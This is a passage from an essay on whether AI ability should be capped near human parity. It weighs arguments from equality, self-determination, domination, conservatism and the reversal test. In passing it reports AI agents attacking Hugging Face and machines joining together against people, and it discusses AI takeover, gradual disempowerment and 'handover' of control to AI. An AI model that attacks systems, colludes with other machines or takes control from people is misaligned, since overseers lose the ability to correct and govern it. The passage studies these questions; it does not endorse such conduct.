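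Hume was probably wrong that the strong owe no justice to those too weak to make their resentment felt. A baby is that weak, and most people think that justice protects babies. Chesterman describes a similar dispute over Tommy and Kiko, two chimpanzees whose lawyers asked American courts to recognise them as legal persons. The courts refused, reasoning that rights come with duties, and critics answered that infants and people in comas have no duties either. But babies have parents and police officers to defend them, and those adults can make their own resentment felt. So Hume may still have been right that justice seldom lasts unless somebody can enforce it.

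It is hard to say who would enforce equal standing against machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect human rights and would design their successors to want the same. Any machine that broke the rules would then face opposition from other machines. People might also play rival machines off against each other, a version of Hobbes's point that the weak can join with others against the strong. But machines can join together too, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. People also have leverage for now because they control the power stations and chip factories, but they will have less if machines come to run these facilities.

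Some philosophers think that fair shares depend on what each side could get by bargaining. This theory would let people keep most of the world's resources while they are stronger than machines. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it comes close to "might makes right." It would also give machines nearly everything once they were stronger, so it is risky for people to rely on now.

Fear of powerlessness is a good reason to keep machines from becoming much more powerful than people, but power and intelligence are different. A large number of mediocre agents with access to the electricity grid have far more power than a superb mathematician locked in a room. The laboratory's proof also removes much of the worry, because a machine that reliably does what people ask has no demands of its own to press against them. Like a cannon, such a machine is not a party to justice, and its power belongs to whoever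 gives it orders.

### The people who give the orders

Lee Silver predicted that rich families might become a separate species through genetic enhancement. Most versions of this story barely describe the government that lets it happen. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, sets it in a decent liberal democracy, where people's distrust of one another, biases and resistance to knowledge might still produce an enhanced elite and a vast underclass. If distrust can keep people away from a useful technology, offering it to everyone won't be enough to close the gap.

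The owners of very capable AI could pull ahead much faster than a genetic elite, and they would depend less on everyone else. An enhanced family would still need other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Every ruler so far has depended on such people, who have sometimes gone on strike or refused to fire on a crowd. A ruler whose machines could do all of these jobs would not need their cooperation. This could happen even if the machines had no moral status and the ruler were no cleverer than before.

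The best argument from equality for a limit near human parity is that rulers need people until machines can replace them. But most guards, informers and clerks are not experts, so a ceiling at human parity would still let one owner replace millions of them with copies of a slightly weaker machine. The ceiling would help by stopping that owner from having better strategists and weapons designers than anyone else could hire. To stop the owner from having far more of them, governments would have to limit how much computing power any one person, company or ministry could control.

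Fair access to enhancement technologies would dispel fears of an enhanced class that exploits everyone else, according to *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, which discusses legislation in Chile. Access can reduce some inequalities. Douglas describes a student, Jane, who can't afford the latest textbook, though her classmates can. If she takes a drug that improves her thinking, she harms their chances in the exam, but they started with an unfair advantage. A cheap AI tutor could help her in the same way, and a ceiling on AI ability might deny her a better one.

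However, access to AI is less secure than an enhancement to one's own body, such as a better memory, which nobody can cancel. A company can withdraw its AI from a customer over a missed payment or an unwelcome opinion. It can also slow the AI down or instruct it to put the company's interests before the customer's. And because the company can run 100,000 copies while a customer runs one, it still decides what most of the copies do.

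Public control deals with that problem directly. Courts and legislatures could decide who may use AI for policing or war, and could require several independent officials to approve each use. The law could also require developers to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. None of this would work if one ministry controlled all the machines, because a government already has an army and a police force and is well placed to misuse the machines too. Control would have to be divided, so that the people who give the orders could not also change the rules on which orders the machines obey.

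A defender of the ceiling could reply that no constitution has ever had to restrain a ruler who needed nobody's cooperation, and that a society might not get a second chance if its constitution failed. This is a strong reason to keep AI, even AI well below human ability, out of armies and police forces until such controls exist. But the reason would no longer apply once the controls had been shown to work, so it supports only a conditional prohibition. It would support a permanent ceiling only if no division of power could ever restrain an owner of very capable machines, and nobody has shown that.

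## Self-determination: whether people could still govern themselves

A country could treat its citizens as equals and prevent any one person from controlling its AI, and its people could still end up deciding very little. Habermas (2003) feared something similar for individuals. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he argued that children whose parents chose their genes to suit a plan might be unable to see themselves as the "undivided author" of their own lives.

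### Plans that nobody can answer

Habermas thinks it is worse for parents to carry out their plans for a child through genes than through violin lessons. Parents who insist on lessons have to talk to the child, who can argue, refuse as a teenager, or work out as an adult what the lessons did. A child whose genes were chosen has no chance to argue before the choice is made, and can later interpret what the parents intended but not undo it. The child can also never trade places with the parents, since the product cannot "draw up a design for its designer". Habermas thinks that law and morality among equals assume that people could in principle trade places, so nobody should depend irreversibly on another person. He makes an exception for preventing extreme harms, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

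Habermas anticipated the reply that people might get used to parents selecting their children's traits, as they did to Copernicus and Darwin. Some children would gladly adopt their parents' ambitions, but parents can't be sure of that in advance, and a child who rejects the plan has no remedy. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a child born with no ear for music has no remedy either, and is no freer to become a violinist than one whose parents selected for mathematics. So Habermas has to rely heavily on the fact that somebody intended the result.

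Habermas's argument does not transfer directly to AI, because a capable machine does not design the people who live alongside it. His complaint might instead apply to the machine, which people do design, if it had moral status.

Habermas's concern about irreversible dependence does apply to machines. If a country let machines run its courts, banks and ministries for sixty years, until nobody alive knew how to do the work, its citizens could complain about a decision but could not take over from the machines. Habermas was writing about people who depend on other people, but the citizens' dependence would be just as irreversible if the machines were not persons.

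People can come to depend on machines of limited ability. Some banks already rely on decades-old programs that few working programmers understand, though those programs can do little except keep accounts. More capable machines would make dependence more likely, because people would have less reason to keep up their own skills. But this dependence would grow one skill at a time, with no special change when machines reached human-level ability.

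### Who could give permission

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), Annas, Andrews and Isasi asked who has the right to make changes that affect the whole species, such as human cloning and genetic changes that children would inherit. They held that "no individual scientist or corporation has the moral warrant to redesign humans", and that only a democratic body representing everyone on the planet could decide. The only candidate they could see was the United Nations. They drafted a treaty under which countries would outlaw both practices, with no opt-outs, but no worldwide treaty of that kind has followed. They also wanted the law to forbid dangerous activities from the start, so that the people who want to go ahead would have to persuade everyone else to change it.

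Building a superintelligence doesn't change human genes, so it isn't a species-altering act in their sense. But their reasoning also applies to decisions that affect everyone and that nobody can opt out of. People who distrust a new drug can refuse to take it, but if a superintelligence were built, they couldn't refuse to live in a world with one.

Stated that broadly, the principle would also condemn the printing press, since nobody could decline to live in a world with it and no world assembly voted on it. A narrower principle would require humanity's consent only for acts that people could not later reverse. Annas and colleagues compare redesigning humans to designing a lethal virus, which fits the narrower principle well because nobody can call back a virus after its release. The narrower principle would also cover the laboratory's machine if people could not switch it off once they relied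 on it.

Either version supports only a conditional prohibition, since humanity could consent. If a representative world assembly voted to build the machine, Annas and colleagues would have no further objection on this ground. However, most supporters of democracy think a majority has no right to abolish all later elections. If building a superintelligence meant giving up self-government for good, a 60% vote might not be enough, and perhaps no vote would be.

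### Kind masters

In 2026 people in the AI industry began actively debating this question. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco regard "handover", their term for giving a benevolent AI control over humanity, as one of the better possible outcomes. People would live in comfort, but the AI would decide civilisation's direction. Teslo quotes the influential blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity once people were satisfied that its aims fully matched theirs. Teslo doubts that democracy would mean anything in such a world, and cannot see at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it.

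The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already given the fullest argument that such a machine would be a disaster even if it were kind. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Researchers who took the remark seriously mostly tried to make sure the machines would be friendly. Sparrow thinks they missed the point, because people would still be pets even if the machines treated them kindly.

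He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Pettit's example, repeated in *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only as long as the rider allows it. Pettit would therefore call the horse unfree, whereas on the rival view, called negative liberty, it is free until the rider pulls the reins.

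In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax that citizens can challenge and repeal is not arbitrary, even for those who voted against it. A dictator's power is still arbitrary when he uses it to give people something they welcome.

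Sparrow's argument then runs as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A being dominates people if it could interfere in their choices at will and they could not stop it, however kindly it behaves.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice, and people could not stop it.
4. So people who lived with a superintelligence, even a friendly one, would not be free.
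5. Freedom matters enough that people should not build one.

This argument comes closer to supporting a permanent ban than anything in the debates about dignity or equality. Sparrow already grants that the machine is kind, so showing its kindness doesn't answer him. Hillis's prediction that people would get used to the changes doesn't answer him either, because they would still be in the machine's power. Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, in case its goodwill ran out.

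The laboratory's proof raises a difficulty for Sparrow. If it shows only that the machine will not harm people, he would say that they still live at its mercy, because it still could. But he concedes that a machine proven unable to act against people would preserve their freedom. He thinks engineers probably could not impose such limits on a superintelligence, and that if they did, its idea of human interests might stay fixed while people's own ideas changed. He also wonders whether something with limits on what it can want would count as an agent. Luck answers this last doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes them less able to act.

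Sparrow's argument applies in full if the machine decides for itself what is good for people, as in a handover. If the machine can only carry out instructions, it is not people's master, but whoever gives the instructions may dominate everyone else. The remedy for that is again to divide control.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that people could keep control of an obedient superintelligence for long. He thinks every alternative to handover proposed so far is either worse than handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, no milder measure would protect self-government from superintelligence. But that supports a ceiling below superintelligence, which could be far above human level. Sparrow doesn't defend a ceiling at human level either. He wants people to reconsider AI research altogether if it risks producing a superintelligence,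 and he allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become AI's pets.

### Whether God would be a tyrant

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the machine. God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should want God not to exist, however good God would be. Luck expects people who hope God exists to reject that conclusion, and therefore one of the premises.

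Luck would give up the idea that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A machine that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, but a better machine would step in. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", as free as they can be while leaving room for a master who interferes only when it is right. He is not confident that a friendly AI would be such a master.

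Some atheists would accept the first result and say they are glad not to have an all-powerful ruler. Believers can reply that being content with a master who already exists is different from making one, and that only making one is a decision people can be held responsible for. The alien example shows that others may need protection from humanity, but not that humanity would be better off under a ruler. Courts already protect outsiders while remaining open to challenge.

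Luck also points out that parents dominate their children, and that children would be worse off if their parents didn't. But people accept parental power largely because it ends. As Habermas observes, children's social dependence on their parents disappears as they grow up. People would never outgrow their dependence on a machine that kept improving.

### Law, markets and advice

Sparrow argues that a free people's government has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must listen to its citizens and they must be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. This answers the suggestion that law could perhaps restrain a superintelligence, since it already restrains many governments that are far stronger than any single citizen. Courts would only be advising a superintelligence that could ignore their orders without consequence, even if it consulted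 every village and complied with every order.

This answer is right about a machine that nobody could stop. For other machines, the law might be enough to restrain them, as it restrains armies, which could overthrow most elected governments but usually don't. Whether people could stop a machine depends on what it controls as well as how intelligent it is. Sparrow takes the idea that superior intelligence brings unstoppable power from other writers on superintelligence, and describes it as an article of faith among them.

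A sceptic might add that people are hardly in charge now. One vote almost never decides an election, and people were never asked whether they wanted a housing market. But voters can remove a government together, which they could not do to a superintelligence. Markets are a harder case. Nobody in particular sets the price of bread, so the bread market has no master in Pettit's sense, but the only employer in a small town may well be one. Sparrow accepts this, writing that many women and many employees will recognise what it is like to depend on someone who could make trouble for them on a whim.

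People already put up with some domination, which shows that they trade freedom against other things but doesn't justify adding more. Luck notes that domination, on Pettit's account, comes in degrees, and a slight degree might be worth accepting for a cure for dementia. AI could also make some people freer. A tenant with a good AI lawyer, for example, would depend less on the landlord's goodwill. Pettit wondered whether human officials were too corruptible to run the free state he described, and whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could do it.

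People can often use AI as a tool for their own ends, as Sparrow agrees, but the right to refuse its advice is of little use to someone who has no time to think about it. This weakens the remaining reply, that most people will meet AI as an adviser they can ignore. Suppose a benefits officer has eight hours to approve or reject 400 machine recommendations, or 72 seconds for each. Approving one takes a click, while rejecting one takes a written explanation. The machine would in practice make nearly all the decisions that are formally the officer's, and it could do so without being as clever as the officer.

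### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a whole society could lose the ability to govern itself. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, shop and complain, and partly because companies and rulers need their work. As machines take over that work, institutions have less reason to do what people want. The paper compares such a society to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

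Losses in one area also make the others worse. Companies that employ few people can still grow rich and lobby the government. A government that lives on taxes from those companies has less reason to resist them, and people who get their news and entertainment from machines may come to find the arrangement normal. All this could happen without a machine rebelling or a ruler planning it, which makes the argument different from the fear of an owner with an army of machines. The laboratory's proof offers little protection here, because every machine could be doing exactly what somebody asked, and sensible requests could still add up to a result nobody wanted.

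AI below human-level ability could still cause much of this loss of self-government. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, recalls being free to choose which stories to read without knowing why those stories had appeared. The programs that select such stories are far less capable than a human editor, but they influence what millions of people read. A government could likewise hand most of its routine decisions to systems that are worse than a good civil servant but much cheaper.

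Replacing everyone in an institution would probably require machines close to human level at most kinds of work. Until then, institutions would need some people, and those people could strike. This favours a ceiling on AI ability, but a ceiling would protect fewer people than it seems to. If only one worker in twenty could still do something that machines could not, that worker would have great bargaining power and the other nineteen would have almost none. A rule limiting what institutions may delegate to machines would help all twenty as citizens. It could require human officials to make certain decisions, with enough time and staff to reject a machine's recommendations, and it would also apply to machines that a ceiling would still allow.

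### What people say when pollsters ask

Surveys show that most Americans want slower or more closely controlled AI, which is not the same as wanting a permanent limit on its abilities. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Four in five chose the rules. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults that June, and a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which they could have without limiting what AI can do.

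In a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so the wording deserves some suspicion. The bigger problem is that the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable with people who want a permanent ban.

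Support for handover seems to be higher in the AI industry than among the public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public, but cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support it, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate may be rough. Amodei has said neither he nor Anthropic supports handover. Williams doubts this because of what Amodei has written elsewhere and because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

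### Who sets the limit, and for how long

If self-determination is a reason to limit AI, it also restricts who may set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei decide, even if he means well. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei had compared his outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. OpenAI could also withdraw Altman and Brockman's promise to keep people in control of the future.

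A national limit on AI gives a say only to that country's voters. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes a natural objection to letting a small group in one country control AI and decide who will be a first-class or second-class citizen of the new world. The objection applies to a ban as well as to a race. If the United States used its influence over chip supplies to impose a permanent ceiling on AI everywhere, a patient in Nairobi would lose a possible cure without having had a vote. But the two cases aren't equal, because other countries can still decide for themselves if one country merely declines to build a superintelligence, and they may lose that choice if it builds one.

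Later generations have no vote in either case. Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas's warning that genetic engineering would lead to "the future bondage of the living to the dead". A permanent ceiling would do something similar, since people in 2526 would live under a limit chosen by people who knew nothing about them. Thomas Jefferson made a broader version of this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He did not think the power of repeal was enough, because repeal takes an organised majority and an old law can survive without one.

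Some permanent rules protect later generations' choices, though. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, and Germans today are arguably freer for it. A ban on machines that nobody could ever remove from power would be a rule of this kind, but a ban on every machine above human-level ability would not, because it would also cover obedient machines that a later generation could use for a while and then switch off.

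Generations can't all have an equal choice about keeping the ban, because the decision stays open only until one of them builds an unstoppable machine. If each generation had a 90% chance of keeping the ban, the chance that ten in a row would keep it would be about 35%. The details of a renewable rule therefore matter a lot, especially what happens when a legislature is too divided to act.

| Rule | If legislators do nothing | Effect on later generations |
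|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban that no one may amend | The ban stays | They have no lawful way to change it |
| Ordinary law with no end date | The ban stays | They can repeal it, but need never discuss it |
| Ban that expires unless renewed | The ban ends | They decide, but may lose the choice through deadlock |
| Ban that stays in force, with a compulsory vote on lifting it | The ban stays | They have to decide, and deadlock ends nothing |

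The fourth rule is better for superintelligence, because a legislature that let the law lapse by accident could not fix the mistake by passing it again after somebody had built an unstoppable machine. Jefferson would have preferred the third rule, and he may have been right for most laws, since passing them again is usually enough.

Cloning offers a precedent. In 1998 Israel banned human cloning for five years to allow time to examine the moral and scientific questions. Annas and colleagues quote a 2002 recommendation by a US National Research Council panel that came closer to the fourth rule. The panel wanted a legally enforceable ban on cloning to produce children, with a scientific review within five years. Legislators would reconsider the ban only if the review found that cloning was likely to be safe and a broad national discussion suggested that it was time to do so.

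A similar rule for AI would have to be international, and its reviews would have to come sooner, because AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Before lifting the ban, legislators would also have to be satisfied that if people later changed their minds, they could still shut the machines down and run their own affairs without them. The panel had no reason to include such a condition.

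## Whether the human level is an arbitrary place to stop

Legislators who agreed on a renewable ban would still have to choose a level of ability, and human parity can seem an odd choice because human intelligence evolved for reasons that had nothing to do with machines. Bostrom and Ord note in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that bigger brains need more food and that the birth canal used to limit the size of a newborn's head. If prehistoric people had eaten better or had wider hips, their descendants might now be cleverer, and a ceiling at human parity would be higher. A permanent ceiling might therefore deny a hospital in the year 3000 a better diagnostic machine because of limits on prehistoric people's diet and anatomy.

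### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias, the mistake of judging an option better because it is how things already are. They cite a study of California electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep the service they had.

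They applied their test to a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent:

1. Someone judges that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. They consider lowering it instead.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. They then have to explain why. If they can't, they probably suffer from status quo bias.

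The reasoning is that intelligence could take many levels, and few of them can be better than the levels just above and below, so it would be a coincidence if people were already at one of those few. People who want to keep a trait as it is can sometimes explain why. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit, and doorways, cars and clothes would no longer fit, so the cost of replacing them is a good enough reason to leave height alone.

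Under the test, people who oppose more capable AI but would not give up any of today's systems have to explain why the AI of late 2026 happens to be the best possible. These people are defending a freeze, which is different from a ceiling at human level. A ceiling would require cuts in fields such as mathematics, where AI has already passed human mathematicians, and leave room for progress in others, such as freelance work, where AI still does worse than professionals on most projects.

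Defenders of the ceiling want to preserve a relation between people and machines, so the quantity to test is machine ability minus human ability, which the ceiling would keep at or below zero. Many defenders would welcome the opposite change, a bigger human lead, so they would pass the test. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass in the same way, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

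People can widen their lead over machines only by making machines less capable or themselves more capable. De Garis's Terrans reject human enhancement, so if they also wanted to keep all of today's AI, they would have to explain why the present gap is the right one. They could do so by showing that some serious harm begins when machines match people, since that would be a reason to stop just short of that point. Of the arguments so far, only the one from rank clearly describes a harm that begins there.

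Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. Someone who likes today's AI and opposes superintelligence may think that the best level lies somewhere between them. The test is a stronger challenge to someone who would forbid a machine slightly better than the best doctor. It covers only consequences, so it doesn't apply to a view like Sparrow's if he holds that people should never accept a master, however good the results.

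### The double reversal test

In Bostrom and Ord's second test, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists develop a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss, and surely people should take it. Many years later the poison begins to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning.

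Nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent that. But letting it happen has the same result as giving the therapy to a healthy population, so anyone who approves of one should, as far as consequences go, approve of the other. A person who judges that people shouldn't reverse the therapy has already taken its risks and drawbacks into account.

This thought experiment is less persuasive when applied to machines. Suppose that hospital systems work just below human level until a fault in the world's chips makes them worse, and engineers improve the software to compensate. Once the faulty chips are replaced, the systems will be better than any doctor, and the ceiling will require engineers to weaken them. That would be wasteful, and some patients might die as a result, but it wouldn't be absurd in the way that poisoning the water would be. Poisoning the water would injure people by damaging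 their brains, but weakening the software would no more wrong the software than fitting a speed limiter wrongs a lorry.

A poison that reduced people's abilities but did not affect machines would be a harder case for the ceiling. Machines just below the human level would now be above it, and a rule based on the gap would require engineers to weaken them just when people most needed help. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the ceiling at the old human level, but then they could no longer justify it by the relation between people and machines. A defender who fears domination might accept weakening the machines, since weakened people are easier to dominate. That position is consistent, but it would be hard to justify to the people who were poisoned.

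### Keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher best known as a socialist, thought people were sometimes right to keep what they have when they could get something better. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its unique material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen would have kept *David*, because valuing a thing includes valuing that particular thing and not only how beautiful it is. Other things, such as a wedding dress, are worth keeping because of what they mean to someone.

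Cohen extended this to human nature, and said he would not want genetic engineers to remove all its bad features, including envy. His view answers the complaint about evolution because, as Pugh and colleagues explain, if people had turned out very different, that other nature would have been the one worth keeping. It also gives opponents of enhancement a reply to the reversal test, since a change in either direction could damage a way of life that people already value. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, calls this a partial rescue, because the reason is real but other reasons may outweigh it.

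Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts the bias as a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets for existing, people should accept the replacement only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

With *x* at 100 and Δ(*x*) at 20, a replacement worth 115 is not good enough, but one worth 125 is. A cure for dementia might well add enough value to justify the replacement. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias, so he might have had to support more capable machines if they could bring decent medicine to people who have none.

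A superhuman machine would be a separate creation and would leave human nature in place, but it might replace a human practice, such as people judging one another in court. Cohen imagined a man who replaces defective bits of his flesh with perfect artificial ones until much of him is artificial, and called it "surely a ghastly scenario". A country could do the same to its courts and schools by replacing judges and teachers with machines as they retire. This is the best use that a defender of the ceiling can make of Cohen, but it doesn't justify a limit on ability. He thought his own college, All Souls, could change as long as it remained what it was. By that standard, a court might remain what it is with a brilliant machine in its library, but even a mediocre machine serving as judge would end the practice of people judging one another.

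The bias also does not last. Bader objects that the replacement would gain the same extra value once it existed, so people who had lived beside superhuman machines for a century would have Cohen's reason to keep them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason on the pain of losing things people are attached to, and later generations will be attached to other things. Cohen's argument therefore gives people alive today a good reason to go slowly, but it would give their descendants an equally good reason to keep whatever they grew up with.

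### Taking humanity's side

Cohen's second reason for preserving human beings was simply "that they are us". The English philosopher Bernard Williams developed this idea further in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He thought nothing is important to the universe, human beings included, because the universe has no point of view. But he argued that human beings matter to one another, and that rescuers who hear that people are in a burning building don't need to know anything more about them to have a reason to help. If Williams is right, defenders of a human-level ceiling on AI needn't show that human ability is special from some neutral standpoint.

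Williams tested the idea by imagining benevolent, reasonable aliens who are better than people at running peaceful societies. They propose to run human society, painlessly removing whatever human customs and prejudices get in the way. Some people would collaborate on principle. Williams thought that others could resist out of loyalty to their species, and that "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left once the arguments ran out.

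Savulescu replied in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" that this loyalty is no better than racism or sexism. Williams had argued that racists usually offer reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while "it's a human being" needs no further reason. Grau (2016), who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports that Savulescu called this difference an accident, because a racist could also treat race as a reason that needs no support. Savulescu would rather base moral status on properties such as rationality, and on the badness of suffering. Grau replies that a concern can be an accident of history and still be among the deepest people have, and that valuing only rationality has no firmer foundation.

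*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes a man who has time to rescue either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or one person drowning on the other. Most people would forgive him for saving the one if it was his brother, but not if his reason was that they were both white. Species membership is a matter of birth, like race, but people's lives are also bound up with it, as they are with family. Savulescu's comparison doesn't settle which resemblance matters more, so it doesn't refute Williams's view.

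Williams's argument still gives little support to a ceiling on AI ability. Loyalty to human beings could be a reason to build a machine that cures their diseases. Williams never says that the visitors are cleverer than people, only that they have been more successful at running societies. The people who resist them object to being managed, and they could object just as strongly to managers of average intelligence.

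### What is valuable for human beings

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar gives a further reason to treat the human level as special. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), he contrasts his own anthropocentric ideal of enhancement with the objective ideal that transhumanists such as Kurzweil accept, on which a bigger improvement in an ability is always worth more. Agar thinks the value depends partly on human standards, so a very large improvement can be worth less than a small one. According to Progress Educational Trust's review of the book, he thinks a chess player with a chip in the brain would lose the experience of getting better over the years, and with it the point of the game. The reviewer doubts this, because the player might still add some ingenuity of their own.

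Agar's distinction implies that the human scale matters for activities people value doing, and it explains why human chess has survived superhuman programs. But the chip spoils the game because it is inside the player, whereas a program on a separate computer leaves the player free to improve slowly. And when people mainly want a result, such as a vaccine, they have no reason to prefer one that a human-level mind could have found. His view is therefore a better argument against enhancing people than against building machines, and it even suggests leaving superhuman work to machines.

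### Imprecise lines and unjustified ones

Defenders of a human-level limit can fairly complain that critics expect too much of any line. In most countries people legally become adults at 18, although their judgment doesn't suddenly improve on that birthday. The line is imprecise but justified, because judgment improves a great deal during the teens and the state can't examine every teenager. The law therefore needs a number in that range, and any age from 16 to 21 would be defensible, though 40 would not.

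Speed limits show that a line can be justified even without a sudden jump in danger. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 40 miles an hour it hits a pedestrian with about 1.8 times the energy it has at 30. Both the danger and the time drivers save increase smoothly with speed. Officials choose a limit where the harm from more injuries would outweigh the time saved by going a little faster.

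A limit at the human level can be justified without a sudden change at exactly that level, and the difficulty of measuring the level isn't decisive. But there has to be some reason to draw the line in that region. If the harms and benefits of AI both grow smoothly, as with cars, the best place to stop could be far below human ability or far above it, and would be at parity only by coincidence. The age of majority is a more promising comparison, because one harm does become much worse around parity, when displaced workers run out of other mental work to move to. That would justify a line somewhere near the human level, unless reserving jobs for people would solve the problem instead.

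Voting ages and speed limits do not support a permanent cap on AI ability. A limit set by weighing benefits against drawbacks should change when those benefits and drawbacks change. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, Austria lowered its voting age from 18 to 16 in 2007, and officials raise speed limits when roads improve.

### Parity as a place to agree

A more practical defence is that rivals need to stop somewhere, and the human level is where they could most easily agree to stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Economists call such an answer a focal point. People choose it because they expect others to choose it, even if it is no better than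 the alternatives.

Focal points also help people stick to a limit. Schelling observed that armies can keep to a rule of "no gas" more easily than "some gas", because "some" leaves them to argue about how much and where. Similarly, a ceiling at 1.3 times human ability would soon bring proposals for 1.4, while voters and foreign governments could understand "no smarter than people" without a technical explanation.

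The phrase "human level" is clearer than the limit it describes. Sanders and Casar have described their own threshold both as matching human ability and as surpassing it. Other proposals haven't converged on parity either. The Statement on Superintelligence puts its limit well above all humans, and OpenAI would let the limit move. Governments could agree on other obvious limits, such as a round number for training compute or the level of the most capable existing model, and inspectors could check those more easily.

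If governments did converge on human parity as the limit, each would have a good reason to respect it, as drivers do to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. But that reason would disappear if they all agreed on a different limit. It also applies only if they already want a limit, so it can't persuade them to adopt one.

### Lines closer to the harm

Governments could also limit the specific abilities that cause harm. A limit on hacking ability would have addressed the attack on Hugging Face, while a limit on general ability might have allowed OpenAI's agents because they were still worse than people at many other tasks.

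Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, made a general case for such limits in November 2026. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes what a system can accomplish in the world as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge it can use for the task and *C* is control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers discovering something new and acting on it, the second covers following a known recipe, and the third covers the effects of sheer access, which a fool can have too. Take a system with *I* = 0.5, *K* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.5, which scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1. Halving its intelligence lowers the total only to 1.0, but halving its control lowers it to 0.55. This follows from how Luuk built the formula, in which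 every term contains *C*, so it illustrates his view without proving it.

He also simulated agents searching for useful discoveries. An agent of intelligence β picks a useful idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, so it succeeds at each step with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, which makes the cleverer agent 4.8 times faster. Its advantage can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1), however rare useful ideas are. In a simulated digital setting, compulsory waits for authorisation cut the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the cleverer agent had little wasted time to save.

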